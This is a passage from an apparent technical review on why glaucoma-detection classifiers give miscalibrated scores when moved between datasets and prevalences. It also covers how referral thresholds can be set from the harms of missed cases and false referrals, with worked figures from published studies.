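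A glaucoma study from Duke University shows this pattern without any change of site. Mariottoni, Jammal and colleagues (2021, *An objective structural and functional reference standard in glaucoma*) trained a network on photographs from one registry and tested it on other patients from the same registry. About half of the photographs in each group showed glaucoma. The study reports the number of diseased and healthy photographs in each band of scores, so readers can calculate the observed frequency of glaucoma in each band.

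| Score | Photographs | With glaucoma | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 642 | 38 | 0.06 |
| 0.001–0.01 | 173 | 32 | 0.18 |
| 0.01–0.1 | 173 | 57 | 0.33 |
| 0.1–0.5 | 156 | 70 | 0.45 |
| 0.5–0.9 | 125 | 78 | 0.62 |
| 0.9–0.99 | 177 | 141 | 0.80 |
| 0.99–0.999 | 160 | 146 | 0.91 |
| Above 0.999 | 512 | 499 | 0.97 |

Glaucoma was present in about 6% of photographs with scores below 0.001, about 60 times the highest rate those scores imply. The calibration slope between the 0.01–0.1 and 0.9–0.99 bands was only about 0.3. These frequencies are less certain than they would be with 2,118 independent photographs, because the photographs come from 585 eyes. The network still ranked eyes well, with an age-adjusted AUC of 0.92.

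### Prevalence shift and class balancing

A network that is calibrated on its training population will be miscalibrated wherever glaucoma is more or less common, even if diseased and healthy eyes look exactly as they did before. The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule. Let LR(s) be the likelihood ratio of a score s, meaning the share of diseased eyes that get this score divided by the share of healthy eyes that get it. Then

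odds of glaucoma at score s = prevalence odds × LR(s)

where the prevalence odds are π/(1 − π) for a prevalence π. If the eyes look the same at the new site, LR(s) is the same there and only the prevalence odds differ. Dividing the equation for the new site by the one for the training population removes LR(s):

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / training prevalence odds)

Suppose half of the training eyes had glaucoma, and the new site is a screening programme with a prevalence of 3.5%. A score of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The prevalence odds are 1 in the training data and 0.035/0.965, or 0.0363, at the new site. The adjusted odds for the score are therefore 2.33 × 0.0363/1 = 0.085, which is a probability of 7.8%.

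| Score | Probability at 3.5% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.30 | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 3.5% |
| 0.70 | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 78% |

The curve on the reliability diagram lies far below the diagonal and rises steeply only near the right edge. The probability of glaucoma reaches 50% only at a score of about 0.965. The correction in log odds is −3.3 for every eye, so the calibration intercept is −3.3 and the slope stays at 1.

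The training prevalence in the formula is the prevalence the network effectively learned from, which may differ from the share of diseased eyes in the dataset. Developers often balance the classes so that the rarer one has enough influence on training. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, multiplied the loss on each glaucoma photograph by the ratio of healthy to diseased photographs. This weighting trains the network as if half of the eyes had glaucoma, whatever the actual share. Showing the network diseased eyes more often has the same effect. Balancing can therefore make scores too high even for new patients from the training clinic.

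Scores can also be too low. *AIROGS* (de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition whose 101,442 training photographs came from American screening centres. Only 3.2% of them showed referable glaucoma. The organisers added extra cases to the test set, so 16.5% of its gradable photographs showed the disease. If a team had trained a network without balancing the classes, and the network was calibrated at 3.2% prevalence, a score of 0.10 would correspond to about a 40% chance of referable glaucoma on the test set, and the calibration curve would lie above the diagonal.

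A pure prevalence shift leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged, so an external test that reports only these cannot detect it. The shift does change PPV, the share of referred people who have glaucoma. At the pooled sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.93 from Lee's meta-analysis, PPV is 93% where the prevalence is 50%, 59% at 10%, 32% at 3.5%, and 12% at 1%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that prevalence shift disrupted calibration, the choice of threshold and performance estimates across 30 medical image classification tasks.

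The formula assumes that diseased eyes look the same at both sites, which is often doubtful. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists patient selection as a common cause of prevalence shift, and selection tends to change the mix of disease severity as well. In the Duke study, the AUC was 0.96 for severe glaucoma but 0.84 for early glaucoma. A screening programme probably sees more early disease than a specialist clinic does. Its diseased eyes would then get lower scores, and LR(s) would change along with the prevalence.

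### Image shift

A different camera, field of view or population changes the features the network extracts from a photograph, and therefore the logit. If the logits of all eyes move in the same direction, the whole calibration curve moves up or down, much as it does under prevalence shift. If the logits of diseased and healthy eyes overlap more than before, the curve becomes flatter. If they overlap completely, the curve is a horizontal line at the prevalence, because the score no longer distinguishes diseased eyes from healthy ones.

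The direction of the error is hard to predict, unlike the effect of prevalence. Rahman and colleagues trained five standard networks on each of three public datasets and tested them on the other two. The mean AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.702. At thresholds chosen on the original data, the networks correctly classified 87% of healthy eyes in their own datasets but only 51% in the others, and their mean sensitivity fell from 0.83 to 0.73. All five networks trained on ACRIMA, a Spanish dataset, classified most photographs from RIM-ONE as glaucomatous, with specificities between 0.10 and 0.25. But one of the five missed about half of the glaucoma cases in ORIGA, a dataset from Singapore. Differences in prevalence cannot directly cause such changes, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence. The choice of thresholds may have contributed, because most of the ACRIMA networks separated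 their validation photographs perfectly, so many thresholds were equally good and the choice among them was arbitrary.

Colour seems to account for part of the drop in AUC. When Rahman and colleagues adjusted every photograph's colours to match the training-set average, the AUC on other datasets rose from 0.702 to 0.755, recovering about a quarter of the drop. Training with strong random colour changes did about as well. A simpler correction that only balances red, green and blue did not help.

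Cropping may account for some of the rest. ACRIMA photographs are close-ups of the optic disc, but other datasets show more of the retina. The software resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the disc covers fewer pixels in a wider view. For a network trained on close-ups, the cup is then smaller than it was in the training images. The experiments do not separate this effect from differences in labelling.

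A different mix of patients can also make scores wrong at a new site. Alhasson and colleagues point out that the cup-to-disc ratio can be misleading in eyes that are very short-sighted or have tilted, unusually large or unusually small discs. In the earlier invented example, 10% of short-sighted eyes with a score of 0.2 had glaucoma, compared with 30% of other eyes with that score. If short-sighted eyes make up 80% of the eyes with that score instead of half, the overall frequency of glaucoma among them falls from 20% to 14%, even though the frequency within each group is unchanged.

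de Vente and colleagues add other eye diseases and poor image quality to the known causes of worse performance in practice. In their competition, about 14% of the test photographs were too poor to grade, while the training set contained none of these. A network without a separate quality check gives such photographs a score anyway.

### A different diagnosis

The calibration curve can shift when the definition of glaucoma changes, even if the photographs and patients stay the same. The AIROGS graders looked only at photographs and marked an eye as referable if they saw signs of glaucoma that they expected to go with visual field loss. Two graders judged each eye, and a glaucoma specialist decided if they disagreed. The Duke reference standard required matching damage on OCT and a visual field test, and did not use the photograph.

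An invented example shows what this does to a calibrated score. Suppose that a score gives the right probability that graders will call an eye referable. A full examination then finds glaucoma in 60% of the eyes that they call referable and in 2% of the others. If the score says nothing more about the examination once the graders' opinion is known, then

probability of glaucoma on examination = 0.02 + 0.58 × score

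A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a 54% probability of glaucoma, and a score of 1 to 60%. The calibration curve is a straight line that crosses the diagonal near 0.05 and runs far below it at high scores. This looks much like overconfidence, although the network's scores are exactly right for the labels it was trained on.

Many studies also leave out doubtful cases, which a clinic cannot do. Mariottoni and colleagues excluded 4,899 photographs, a third of their total, because the OCT and visual field results met neither the definition of glaucoma nor that of a normal eye. The network's scores for these suspects varied widely, with a median of 0.064 and a quarter above 0.82.

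Including glaucoma suspects would change how often photographs with a given score show glaucoma, even with the same cameras and patient population. Adding them in proportion would bring about 1,060 suspects into the test set. Without them, 89% of photographs with scores above 0.5 showed glaucoma. If suspects were counted as not having glaucoma, this would fall to an estimated 70% or less. If they were counted as having it, the frequency of glaucoma among photographs with scores below 0.1 would rise from 13% to an estimated 43% at least.

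Scores that are calibrated for eyes can also be miscalibrated for people. In the AIROGS training set, 3.2% of photographs but 4.3% of patients had referable glaucoma, because many patients had it in only one eye. A common shortcut is to give each person the higher of their two eye scores, but this score may not be calibrated even if the eye scores are. Suppose that 1,000 people have a score of 0.2 for both eyes, and that 200 left eyes and 200 right eyes have glaucoma, as the scores predict. If 100 people have it in both eyes, then 300 people (30%) have glaucoma, although everyone's higher score is 0.2.

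The higher of a person's two eye scores can also be too high. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have glaucoma, always in both eyes. Each photograph looks suspicious with probability 0.8 if the person has the disease and 0.2 if not, independently for the two eyes. On average, 640 eyes look suspicious and 320 of them are diseased, so the calibrated score for each is 0.5. About 480 people have at least one such eye and get 0.5 as their higher score, but only 192 of them, or 40%, have glaucoma. The score is too high because taking the higher one discards the evidence from a normal-looking photograph of the other eye. Which of the two errors is larger depends on how often the disease is one-sided and how much the scores vary between a person's eyes, so the evaluator has to check calibration for people directly.

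### Twelve transfers between public datasets

Alhasson and colleagues' August 2026 study is one of the few that measured calibration as well as AUC when glaucoma classifiers moved between datasets. It used four public datasets that differ in most of the ways described above.

| Dataset | Photographs | With glaucoma | Test photographs | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIM-ONE | 485 | 35% | 97 | Disc |
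| DRISHTI-GS | 101 | 69% | 21 | Full image |
| HYGD | 747 | 73% | 150 | Full image |
| ORIGA | 650 | 26% | 131 | Disc |

The team trained six models on each of four datasets and tested them on all four, which gives twelve transfers from one dataset to another. They repeated this with five random seeds and four ways of preparing the images. One model, a hybrid, was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used both features from a fixed image network and hand-designed measures of texture and edges. Four were versions of VGG16, an older image network, and some of these also learned from unlabelled photographs or began by learning to remove noise from images. The sixth was a small network with about 390,000 parameters.

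The hybrid had the best AUC, but it fell from 0.897 within datasets to 0.580 across them, and its accuracy fell from 0.870 to 0.569. The table below gives averages for all six models, which differ slightly from these figures.

| Model | AUC within | AUC across | ECE within | ECE across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid random forest | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
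| VGG16, unlabelled photographs | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Small network | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, noise removal and unlabelled photographs | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| VGG16, noise removal | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The paper's headline figures for the lowest mean ECE are 0.162 within datasets, from the hybrid model, and 0.250 across datasets, from VGG16 with noise removal. The paper recommends the VGG16 network where reliable probabilities are the priority, but on other datasets it ranked eyes no better than chance, and giving everyone the local prevalence as their score would have produced more reliable probabilities.

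This network's ECE oddly improved on unfamiliar data, possibly because training balanced the classes twice. The five neural networks saw equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes during training, and the loss also gave more weight to the rarer class. If those weights came from the original class counts, ORIGA, with 26% glaucoma, would act like a dataset with 74%, and HYGD, with 73%, would act like one with 27%. A network that could not tell eyes apart and output this effective prevalence for every eye would have a mean ECE of about 0.41 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.17 on the others, because the effective prevalence of one dataset is often close to the true prevalence of another. This explanation fits the pattern, but the published figures cannot confirm it.

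The transfer with the highest AUC was VGG16 from RIM-ONE to ORIGA, with an AUC of 0.766 but an accuracy of only 0.323. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.545. Together, the two accuracy figures imply a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity of about 0.09, so the network called almost every eye glaucomatous. Its scores still partly separated glaucomatous eyes from healthy ones, and a higher threshold would have classified them more accurately.

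The evidence on thresholds is less clear than the paper suggests. The text describes large drift in the selected thresholds, but one table gives mean shifts below 0.02 for every model, and another implies shifts of up to 0.07. Small mean shifts are expected because the team always chose the threshold on the dataset used for training, whether they tested the model on that dataset or a different one. The comparison therefore does not measure how far the best threshold at the new site lies from the old one.

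These results are probably worse than a well-made current system would achieve. The datasets are small, especially DRISHTI-GS. The networks are old designs, and some ranked eyes poorly even on their own datasets. The AIROGS competition had a far larger and more varied training set, from 486 centres and at least nine types of camera. On REFUGE, which none of the teams had trained on, their algorithms had a mean AUC of 0.95, against 0.94 for algorithms that had trained on REFUGE itself. Sourav and colleagues' network, which was trained on photographs taken at two hospitals, reached 0.816 on other photographs from REFUGE. G-RISK also ranked eyes well at new sites. Variety in the training data probably matters, but adding a second dataset may not be enough. When Rahman and colleagues trained on two datasets, the AUC on the third was 0.695, no better than the 0.702 from training on one.

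AIROGS ranked teams on discrimination and on recognising ungradable photographs. It did not measure calibration, so its results do not show whether the scores could be read as probabilities on REFUGE.

In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained somewhat newer networks on American mammograms and tested them on Chinese, Indian and British ones. AUC fell by between 0.165 and 0.320, and one network's ECE reached 0.40 on the Chinese images. Temperature scaling fitted on the American data corrects the overconfidence present there, but it lowered ECE at the new sites by only 0.01 to 0.05, so most of the error came from the change of site. They could not say which part of that change was responsible, because detector, prevalence, labels and patients all changed at once. Alhasson and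 colleagues' datasets have the same problem.

For a clinic, the most important distinction is between a network whose scores are wrong and one that no longer reliably ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones. Recalibration with suitable local data can correct the scores, but it cannot restore the ranking, because a function that maps higher scores to higher probabilities leaves the order of the eyes unchanged. Suppose a network has an AUC of 0.58 at a site with 3.5% prevalence, and its logits are normally distributed with the same spread in diseased and healthy eyes. After perfect recalibration, about 95% of healthy eyes would have scores between 1.9% and 5.8%. Those scores would be well calibrated but too similar to be much help in deciding whom to refer.

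## Setting thresholds when the scores are off

A screening programme has to decide whom to refer even if its scores are not probabilities. Developers often set the threshold at 0.5, at the score that best balances sensitivity and specificity on their validation data, or at the score that gives a fixed specificity. None of these methods accounts for the harm of a missed case relative to that of a false referral. A threshold can be derived from those two harms, but it gives the right referrals only if the scores are calibrated.

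### Thresholds from validation data

If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 refers everyone who is more likely than not to have glaucoma. That makes sense only if missing a case is exactly as bad as referring a healthy person. Few people would think so, because glaucoma is irreversible.

Rahman and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. As the threshold is lowered, J rises as long as the newly referred eyes include a larger share of all diseased eyes than of all healthy eyes. It peaks where the two shares are equal and the likelihood ratio is 1. By Bayes' rule, the risk at that score equals the prevalence, so maximising J means referring every eye whose risk is above the average for the dataset. That average is 50% if half of the validation eyes have glaucoma, but it might be 3.5% in a screening population.

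The peak is also hard to locate with few photographs. Rahman and colleagues had about 70 to 110 photographs in each validation set, and the thresholds of their 45 networks ranged from 0.08 to 0.95.

A fixed specificity limits how many healthy people go to a specialist. Hemelings and colleagues cite the charity Prevent Blindness America's minimum of 85% sensitivity at 95% specificity. A threshold chosen this way depends only on the scores of healthy eyes, so it fails if a new camera changes those scores. Sourav and colleagues combined three general networks with a fourth that analyzes only the optic disc, and chose a threshold that gave 90% specificity on their own validation photographs. On REFUGE, the specificity at that threshold was 26%. Their default rule, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, had a specificity of 93% on their own photographs and 41% on REFUGE.

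Sensitivity can also fall while specificity stays about the same. *A hybrid multi model artificial intelligence approach for glaucoma screening* reports about 94% sensitivity at 95% specificity on its whole test set. On a screening dataset and a set of eyes whose glaucoma had not yet affected the visual field, sensitivity was 81% to 83% and specificity was 91% to 94%.

### A threshold based on harm

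Let F be the harm of a false referral and M the harm of a missed case, meaning how much worse off a person with glaucoma is without a referral than with one. For someone whose probability of glaucoma is p,

expected harm of referring = (1 − p) × F

expected harm of not referring = p × M

Referral is the better choice when the second is larger. At the threshold t the two are equal, so (1 − t) × F = t × M, which gives

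t = F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of the harms matters. If one missed case is as bad as 19 false referrals, t is 1/20, or 5%. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a ratio of 99 gives 1%. A threshold of 50% means a ratio of 1. (Net benefit, which evaluates a classifier over a whole population, uses the same ratio.)

People disagree about how to weigh missed cases against false referrals. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of software for other retinal diseases, used thresholds meant to give 99% sensitivity because missed cases are generally considered more serious in screening. Lima-Cabrita, Wehbi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based glaucoma screening in primary care*, describe false referrals as the main potential harm. They argue that glaucoma found by screening progresses slowly, and that repeated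 screening gives another chance to catch a missed case.

These views are compatible if one is about a single error and the other about all errors combined. In a population of 10,000 with a prevalence of 3.5%, one percentage point of specificity affects about 97 people, and one percentage point of sensitivity affects 3.5. A point of specificity therefore matters more than a point of sensitivity unless a missed case is at least 28 times as bad as a false referral. A Dutch cost model, *The Cost Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence Based Population Wide Screening Program*, assumed 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Eye News reports that specificity mattered more than sensitivity in keeping the programme cost-effective.

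### A 5% threshold on raw scores

In the derivation, p is the actual frequency of glaucoma among people with the same score. Substituting the raw score for p is correct only if the scores are calibrated, at least near the threshold.

Suppose a programme with a prevalence of 3.5% uses a network calibrated for a population in which half of the eyes have glaucoma, as in the earlier example of prevalence shift. The programme considers a missed case as bad as 19 false referrals, so it refers everyone with a raw score of 0.05 or more. A score of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 0.0526. By the formula for prevalence shift, the actual odds are 0.0526 × 0.0363 = 0.0019, so the programme is referring people with a risk as low as 0.19%. That threshold would be reasonable only if one missed case were as bad as about 524 false referrals.

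The same formula converts a 5% risk threshold into the correct raw-score threshold. A 5% risk has odds of 0.0526, and dividing by 0.0363 gives odds of 1.45, which correspond to a raw score of 0.59.

The difference in referrals is large. Suppose the network has an AUC of 0.95, and its logits are normally distributed with the same spread in diseased and healthy people. The table shows the results for 10,000 people, 350 of whom have glaucoma. The last column gives the number of false referrals that, together, would have to be as bad as one missed case for the threshold to be right.

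| Rule | Raw threshold | Risk at threshold | Healthy people referred | Cases missed | Implied harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, applied to raw scores | 0.05 | 0.19% | 5,220 | 3 | 524 |
| Default of 0.5, or best balance | 0.50 | 3.5% | 1,181 | 43 | 28 |
| 5%, corrected for prevalence | 0.59 | 5% | 896 | 55 | 19 |
| 95% specificity | 0.75 | 10% | 483 | 87 | 9 |

Applying the 5% threshold to the raw scores means referring more than half of the population. The default threshold of 0.5 does much better, but only because the local prevalence happens to be close to 5%. In a network trained on equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a risk equal to the local prevalence. Where 1% of people have glaucoma, the same default would mean referring people with a risk as low as 1%.

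The right raw threshold therefore changes with prevalence. The threshold that corresponds to a 5% risk is 0.32 where the prevalence is 10%, 0.59 where it is 3.5%, and 0.84 where it is 1%. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* recommends adjusting thresholds to the prevalence of each site. If the eyes looked the same from site to site, a raw threshold of 0.75 would keep its specificity of 95% at all three prevalences, but the risk for an eye scoring exactly 0.75 would be 25%, 10% and 3% respectively.

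### Two thresholds and three bands

Many programmes prefer a middle option, such as repeating the photograph or inviting the person back in a year. The thresholds for the three bands follow from the harms in the same way. In this invented example, the unit of harm is one false referral.

| Action | Harm if healthy | Harm if glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 19 |
| Recheck | 0.25 | 6.75 |
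| Refer | 1 | 0 |

In the example, a recheck does a healthy person a quarter as much harm as a referral. For someone with glaucoma, a recheck means a delay and some chance of being missed again, which together are assumed to do about a third as much harm as a missed case.

No action and a recheck are equally good when 19p = 6.75p + 0.25(1 − p), which gives odds of 0.25/12.25, or 1/49, and a risk of 2%. A recheck and a referral are equally good when 6.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 1 − p, which gives odds of 0.75/6.75, or 1/9, and a risk of 10%. The programme should therefore do nothing below 2%, recheck from 2% up to 10%, and refer at 10% or above.

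A middle band is not always worthwhile. At a risk of 5%, doing nothing and referring each have an expected harm of 0.95, compared with 0.575 for a recheck. If the harm of a recheck to a healthy person were 0.7 instead of 0.25, its expected harm would be 1.0, and the programme would do better with a single threshold.

With the same network and a prevalence of 3.5%, risks of 2% and 10% correspond to raw scores of about 0.36 and 0.75. Of the 10,000 people, 7,942 get no further action, 1,312 get a recheck and 746 get a referral. These groups include 28, 59 and 263 people with glaucoma, so about 35% of those referred have the disease.

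If the programme put its thresholds at raw scores of 0.02 and 0.10, it would refer about 4,330 people, of whom 8% have glaucoma. It would recheck another 2,720, although only about 0.2% of them have the disease. That rate is lower than the 0.35% among people whom the correct thresholds would neither refer nor recheck.

A programme with suitable data can find such thresholds by fitting a curve of the outcome against the score. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* did this for macular degeneration, using software that scores disease activity. Patients had a 20% probability of receiving an injection at a score of 33.3 and 80% at 63.8.

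### Resetting the threshold on local data

A programme with a single threshold arguably does not need calibrated scores. If people with higher scores also have higher actual risks, then for every threshold on actual risk, there is a threshold on the raw score that refers the same people. In the example, the people with a raw score of at least 0.59 are exactly those with a risk of at least 5%. A programme that knows the diagnoses of enough local people can try different raw thresholds and keep the one that minimises false referrals plus 19 times the missed cases, and correcting the scores first would not change who it refers.

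*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes a project in Manila that adjusted its threshold in this way. The project used software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and raised the threshold from 25 to 28 after two weeks of collecting data.

With the default rule, Sourav and colleagues' combined system flagged 76 of the 80 diseased eyes in REFUGE, but also about 424 of the 720 healthy ones. At the threshold that gives 90% specificity on REFUGE itself, it would flag 56 diseased and 72 healthy eyes. This change avoids about 352 false referrals but misses 20 more cases, so whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. It avoids about 18 false referrals for each additional missed case, so the two options would be almost equally good for a programme with a harm ratio of 19.

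Rahman and colleagues tested the approach by resetting each network's threshold to maximise J on a labelled 10% of the new dataset, then evaluating the network on the other 90%. Mean specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670, but mean sensitivity fell from 0.726 to 0.609. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.616 to 0.639, and the confidence interval for the gain included zero. The largest gain was for networks trained on ACRIMA and tested on RIM-ONE. Their specificity rose from 0.187 to 0.602 and sensitivity fell from 0.917 to 0.606.

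More labels would not have helped much, since balanced accuracy was 0.645 with labels from 30% of the new dataset instead of 10%. The mean AUC on the new datasets was 0.702. At that AUC, no threshold could give a balanced accuracy above about 0.646 if the logits were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. Resetting the thresholds therefore probably achieved nearly all it could, and the remaining errors came from poor ranking.

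### G-RISK on thirteen datasets

Hemelings and colleagues' 2023 study of G-RISK is an unusually broad test of one threshold at many sites. They trained the network on 23,930 photographs of 6,486 people from the glaucoma clinic at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. G-RISK predicts a cup-to-disc ratio instead of choosing between two classes, so it is a regression network with no sigmoid at the end.

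The team expected a continuous target to teach the network more about mild and moderate damage than a yes-or-no label would. A network with nearly the same design, trained on yes-or-no labels, had an AUC of 0.87 on REFUGE, compared with 0.95 for G-RISK. In the Australian population study, its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.97 for G-RISK when scored per eye. G-RISK also did better than the cup-to-disc ratio. On PAPILA, with suspects counted as healthy, G-RISK had an AUC of 0.882, and the best AUC from ratios measured on the photographs was 0.789.

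The tests used 149,455 photographs from 13 data sources, with glaucoma prevalence from 1% to 56%. To reduce image shift, the team cropped or padded each photograph to the same 30-degree view centred on the optic disc.

The calibration curves were roughly S-shaped. In the large datasets, the share of eyes with glaucoma hardly changed until the score reached about 0.6, then rose. Datasets with a prevalence below 10% all had similar curves. The curve for ACRIMA came closest to the diagonal, probably because 56% of its photographs show glaucoma and the network's scores are mostly in the middle of the scale.

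For each dataset, the team found the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity were closest. These balanced thresholds ranged from 0.58 on REFUGE to 0.78 on PAPILA when people were scored and suspects counted as healthy. Part of this variation came from definitions. In the Australian study, the balanced threshold was 0.65 for eyes and 0.70 for people, because each person received the higher of two scores. For PAPILA photographs, it was 0.64 if suspects counted as glaucoma and 0.70 if they did not. Balanced thresholds were also high in two datasets with many other eye diseases or many people with diabetes, at 0.75 and 0.74.

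The team then applied a threshold of 0.70 to every dataset, because doctors often use that value for the cup-to-disc ratio. Specificity ranged from 0.70 to 0.99 and sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.94. The table shows seven of the datasets, with the PPV calculated from the other columns.

| Dataset | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German population study, people | 1.1% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 15% |
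| Australian population study, people | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 27% |
| AIROGS | 3.1% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 17% |
| REFUGE | 10% | 0.77 | 0.99 | 90% |
| PAPILA, people | 19% | 0.94 | 0.70 | 43% |
| ORIGA | 26% | 0.68 | 0.86 | 63% |
| ACRIMA | 56% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 88% |

The results for the three low-prevalence datasets can also be used to estimate the actual risk at different scores. In the German study, raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.72 lowered sensitivity from 98.4% to 90.3% and raised specificity from 90% to 95%. About 10 of the 125 people with glaucoma and about 570 of the 11,400 without it therefore scored between those thresholds, so the risk in this range was about 1.7%.

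| Dataset | Score | With glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| German study, people | 0.67–0.72 | 1.7% |
| | 0.72–0.75 | 4% |
| | 0.75 and above | 26% |
| Australian study, people | 0.67–0.73 | 3% |
| | 0.73–0.77 | 11% |
| | 0.77 and above | 47% |
| AIROGS, photographs | 0.74–0.78 | 6% |
| | 0.78–0.82 | 14% |
| | 0.82 and above | 46% |

In all three, a risk of 5% seems to fall at a score between 0.72 and 0.76. The estimates for the German and Australian studies are rough, because their lower ranges contain only 5 to 12 cases each. Still, they suggest that one harm-based threshold might work reasonably well across screening populations, even though the balanced thresholds vary so much across all the datasets. A programme that applied its 5% threshold directly to G-RISK's scores would refer everyone, because the lowest scores are around 0.2.

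In the German study, raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.75 reduces sensitivity from 98% to 81%. A new camera that lowered every score by 0.08 would have the same effect if the threshold stayed at 0.67.

### A preset threshold in Lisbon

Lima-Cabrita and colleagues tested MONA-GLC, a successor to G-RISK, in a primary care centre in Lisbon. They fixed the threshold at 0.73 before the study, using results from earlier datasets that included AIROGS and the German population study, and did not adjust it to local data. The centre screened 671 people aged 55 to 65, most of whom had diabetes. It referred anyone who scored at least 0.73 or had an eye pressure of at least 24 mm Hg.

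Specificity was 95%, as the team had expected. Sensitivity was 78% (95% interval 62% to 89%), below the expected 90%. The software flagged 66 people. Of the 58 who came for a visual field test, 31 had glaucoma, so the PPV was 53%. Pairs of glaucoma specialists looked at the same photographs, and a third specialist settled disagreements. They referred 118 people and had a sensitivity of 75%.

The software's true sensitivity may be lower. The study gave no visual field test to the 512 participants whom neither the screening nor the specialists flagged, and counted them as healthy. If 1% of them had glaucoma, the software would have missed five more cases, and its sensitivity would be 31 out of 45, or 69%.

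The threshold of 0.73 worked fairly well even though the scores were far from calibrated. The mean score was 0.57, while 6% of participants had glaucoma. The team chose the threshold from observed results and did not treat it as a 73% risk, so this supports the argument from rank preservation. The software missed nine people with glaucoma, whose mean score was 0.62. If the scores are normally distributed, lowering the threshold to 0.62 would refer roughly a third of everyone screened, so a new threshold could not find most of these cases without many more referrals.

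### When a new threshold is not enough

To reset a threshold, a programme needs people at the new site whose diagnosis is known. Without them, it can still fix the share of people it refers, for example by referring the highest-scoring 10%. If the classifier still ranks people correctly, these are the 10% at highest risk, but the programme does not know whether the lowest-scoring person it refers has a risk of 5% or 0.2%.

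A small set of labels may not be enough either. Rahman and colleagues' 10% samples contained about 50 to 70 photographs, at least a quarter of which showed glaucoma. At a prevalence of 3.5%, a sample of that size would contain about two cases. Even a sample of 1,000 people would include only 35 cases, and the interval around a measured sensitivity of 85% would extend about 12 percentage points on either side.

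The argument also assumes that the distortion is the same for everyone. If a programme uses two cameras and one of them gives higher scores for the same eyes, a single referral threshold corresponds to a different level of risk for each camera. The programme then needs a separate threshold for each camera, and enough labelled photographs from each to set it.

Sorting scores into three bands requires two thresholds. If only the prevalence has shifted, every logit is off by the same amount, so the logit correction for one threshold also applies to the other. If the scores are also too extreme, the two thresholds need different corrections, and the programme needs enough cases near each threshold to set it.

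Choosing a better threshold does not help a clinician who sees the score itself. Participants in Lisbon had an average score of 0.57, but their average risk of glaucoma was 6%. A doctor who read 0.57 as a 57% chance of glaucoma might alarm the patient or order tests that the lower risk would not justify.

Calibration also matters when a programme combines the score with other information. The Lisbon team avoided having to combine them by giving eye pressure its own threshold. This is simple, but someone just below both thresholds is not referred, even if their combined results imply a higher risk than a pressure of 24 with a very low score, which does lead to referral. Of the 14 people whom the centre referred for pressure alone and who came for testing, only three had glaucoma.

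Genetic risk could also be used in such a combination. In HealthDay's *AI outperforms human experts in detecting glaucoma* (2025), the ophthalmologist Anthony Khawaja hopes that AI and genetic targeting together will make screening affordable. For *Genetic risk score to enhance glaucoma case detection* (2026), Neustaeter, Nolte and colleagues invited 1,829 people from the highest and lowest fifths of genetic risk to test whether preselection can raise the prior probability of the disease.

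One can combine such information with a photograph by multiplying the odds from the score by a factor for the other risk, provided the two are independent among people with glaucoma and among people without it. Suppose that a network's logits are twice as large as they should be. One patient has a raw score of 0.27 and an actual risk of 38%. Another has a raw score of 0.05 and an actual risk of 18% from the photograph alone, but also has a genetic risk that triples the odds. With correct scores, the second patient's combined risk is 40%, slightly above the first patient's 38%. With the raw scores, it is 13%, about half of the first patient's 27%. The network ranked the photographs correctly, but the combined scores rank the patients in the wrong order, so any threshold low enough for the second patient to be referred would also lead to the first being referred.

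## What wrong scores cost patients and clinics

Clinics refer healthy people to specialists when scores are too high and miss people with glaucoma when scores are too low. Sensitivity and specificity are poor guides to how many people are affected, because sensitivity is a share of the people with glaucoma and specificity is a share of the much larger group without it, so the errors are easier to compare as numbers of people.

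### Referrals per 10,000 people

At a threshold of 0.70, G-RISK had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.85 on AIROGS, and a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.99 on REFUGE. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 300 of whom have glaucoma, and its software performs as G-RISK did on one of these two datasets.

| Performance | Cases found | Cases missed | False referrals | PPV |
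|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (0.94 and 0.85) | 282 | 18 | 1,455 | 16% |
| Specific (0.77 and 0.99) | 231 | 69 | 97 | 70% |

The sensitive version finds 51 more cases than the specific one but makes 1,358 more false referrals, about 27 for each extra case. It also fills five times as many appointments. Youden's J is similar for the two, at 0.79 and 0.76. The sensitive version classifies 85% of people correctly and the specific one 98%, but a programme that referred nobody would classify 97% correctly.

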